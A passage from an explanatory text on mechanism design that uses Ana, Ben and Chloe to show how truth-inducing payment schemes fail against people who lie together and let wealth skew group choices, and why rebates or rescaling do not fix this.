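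Payments also fail to deter people who lie together. If Ben and Chloe each claim that Y is worth $1,000, Y wins and neither pays anything, because Y would still win if either claim were removed.

An even more serious objection is that payments let wealth affect the weights again, as auctions for influence do. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen note that such schemes measure everyone's values in money. Suppose Ana is much richer than Ben and Chloe, so a dollar matters ten times as much to each of them as to her. Her $100 gain from X then benefits her no more than Ben's $10 gain from Y benefits him, and Y also benefits Chloe. The system still chooses X, even if everyone is honest about what they would pay.

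Fixed rebates for poorer people would not change this choice. A rebate could make Ben richer, but the system would still choose by adding up dollar values. Sun and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, any other payments that keep people honest can differ from these only by amounts that don't depend on a group's own report. The designer could instead multiply Ben's and Chloe's dollar values by ten before adding them up, and adjust the payments to match. That would make Y win, but the designer would first have to know how much a dollar matters to each person, and the payments give nobody a reason to reveal that.
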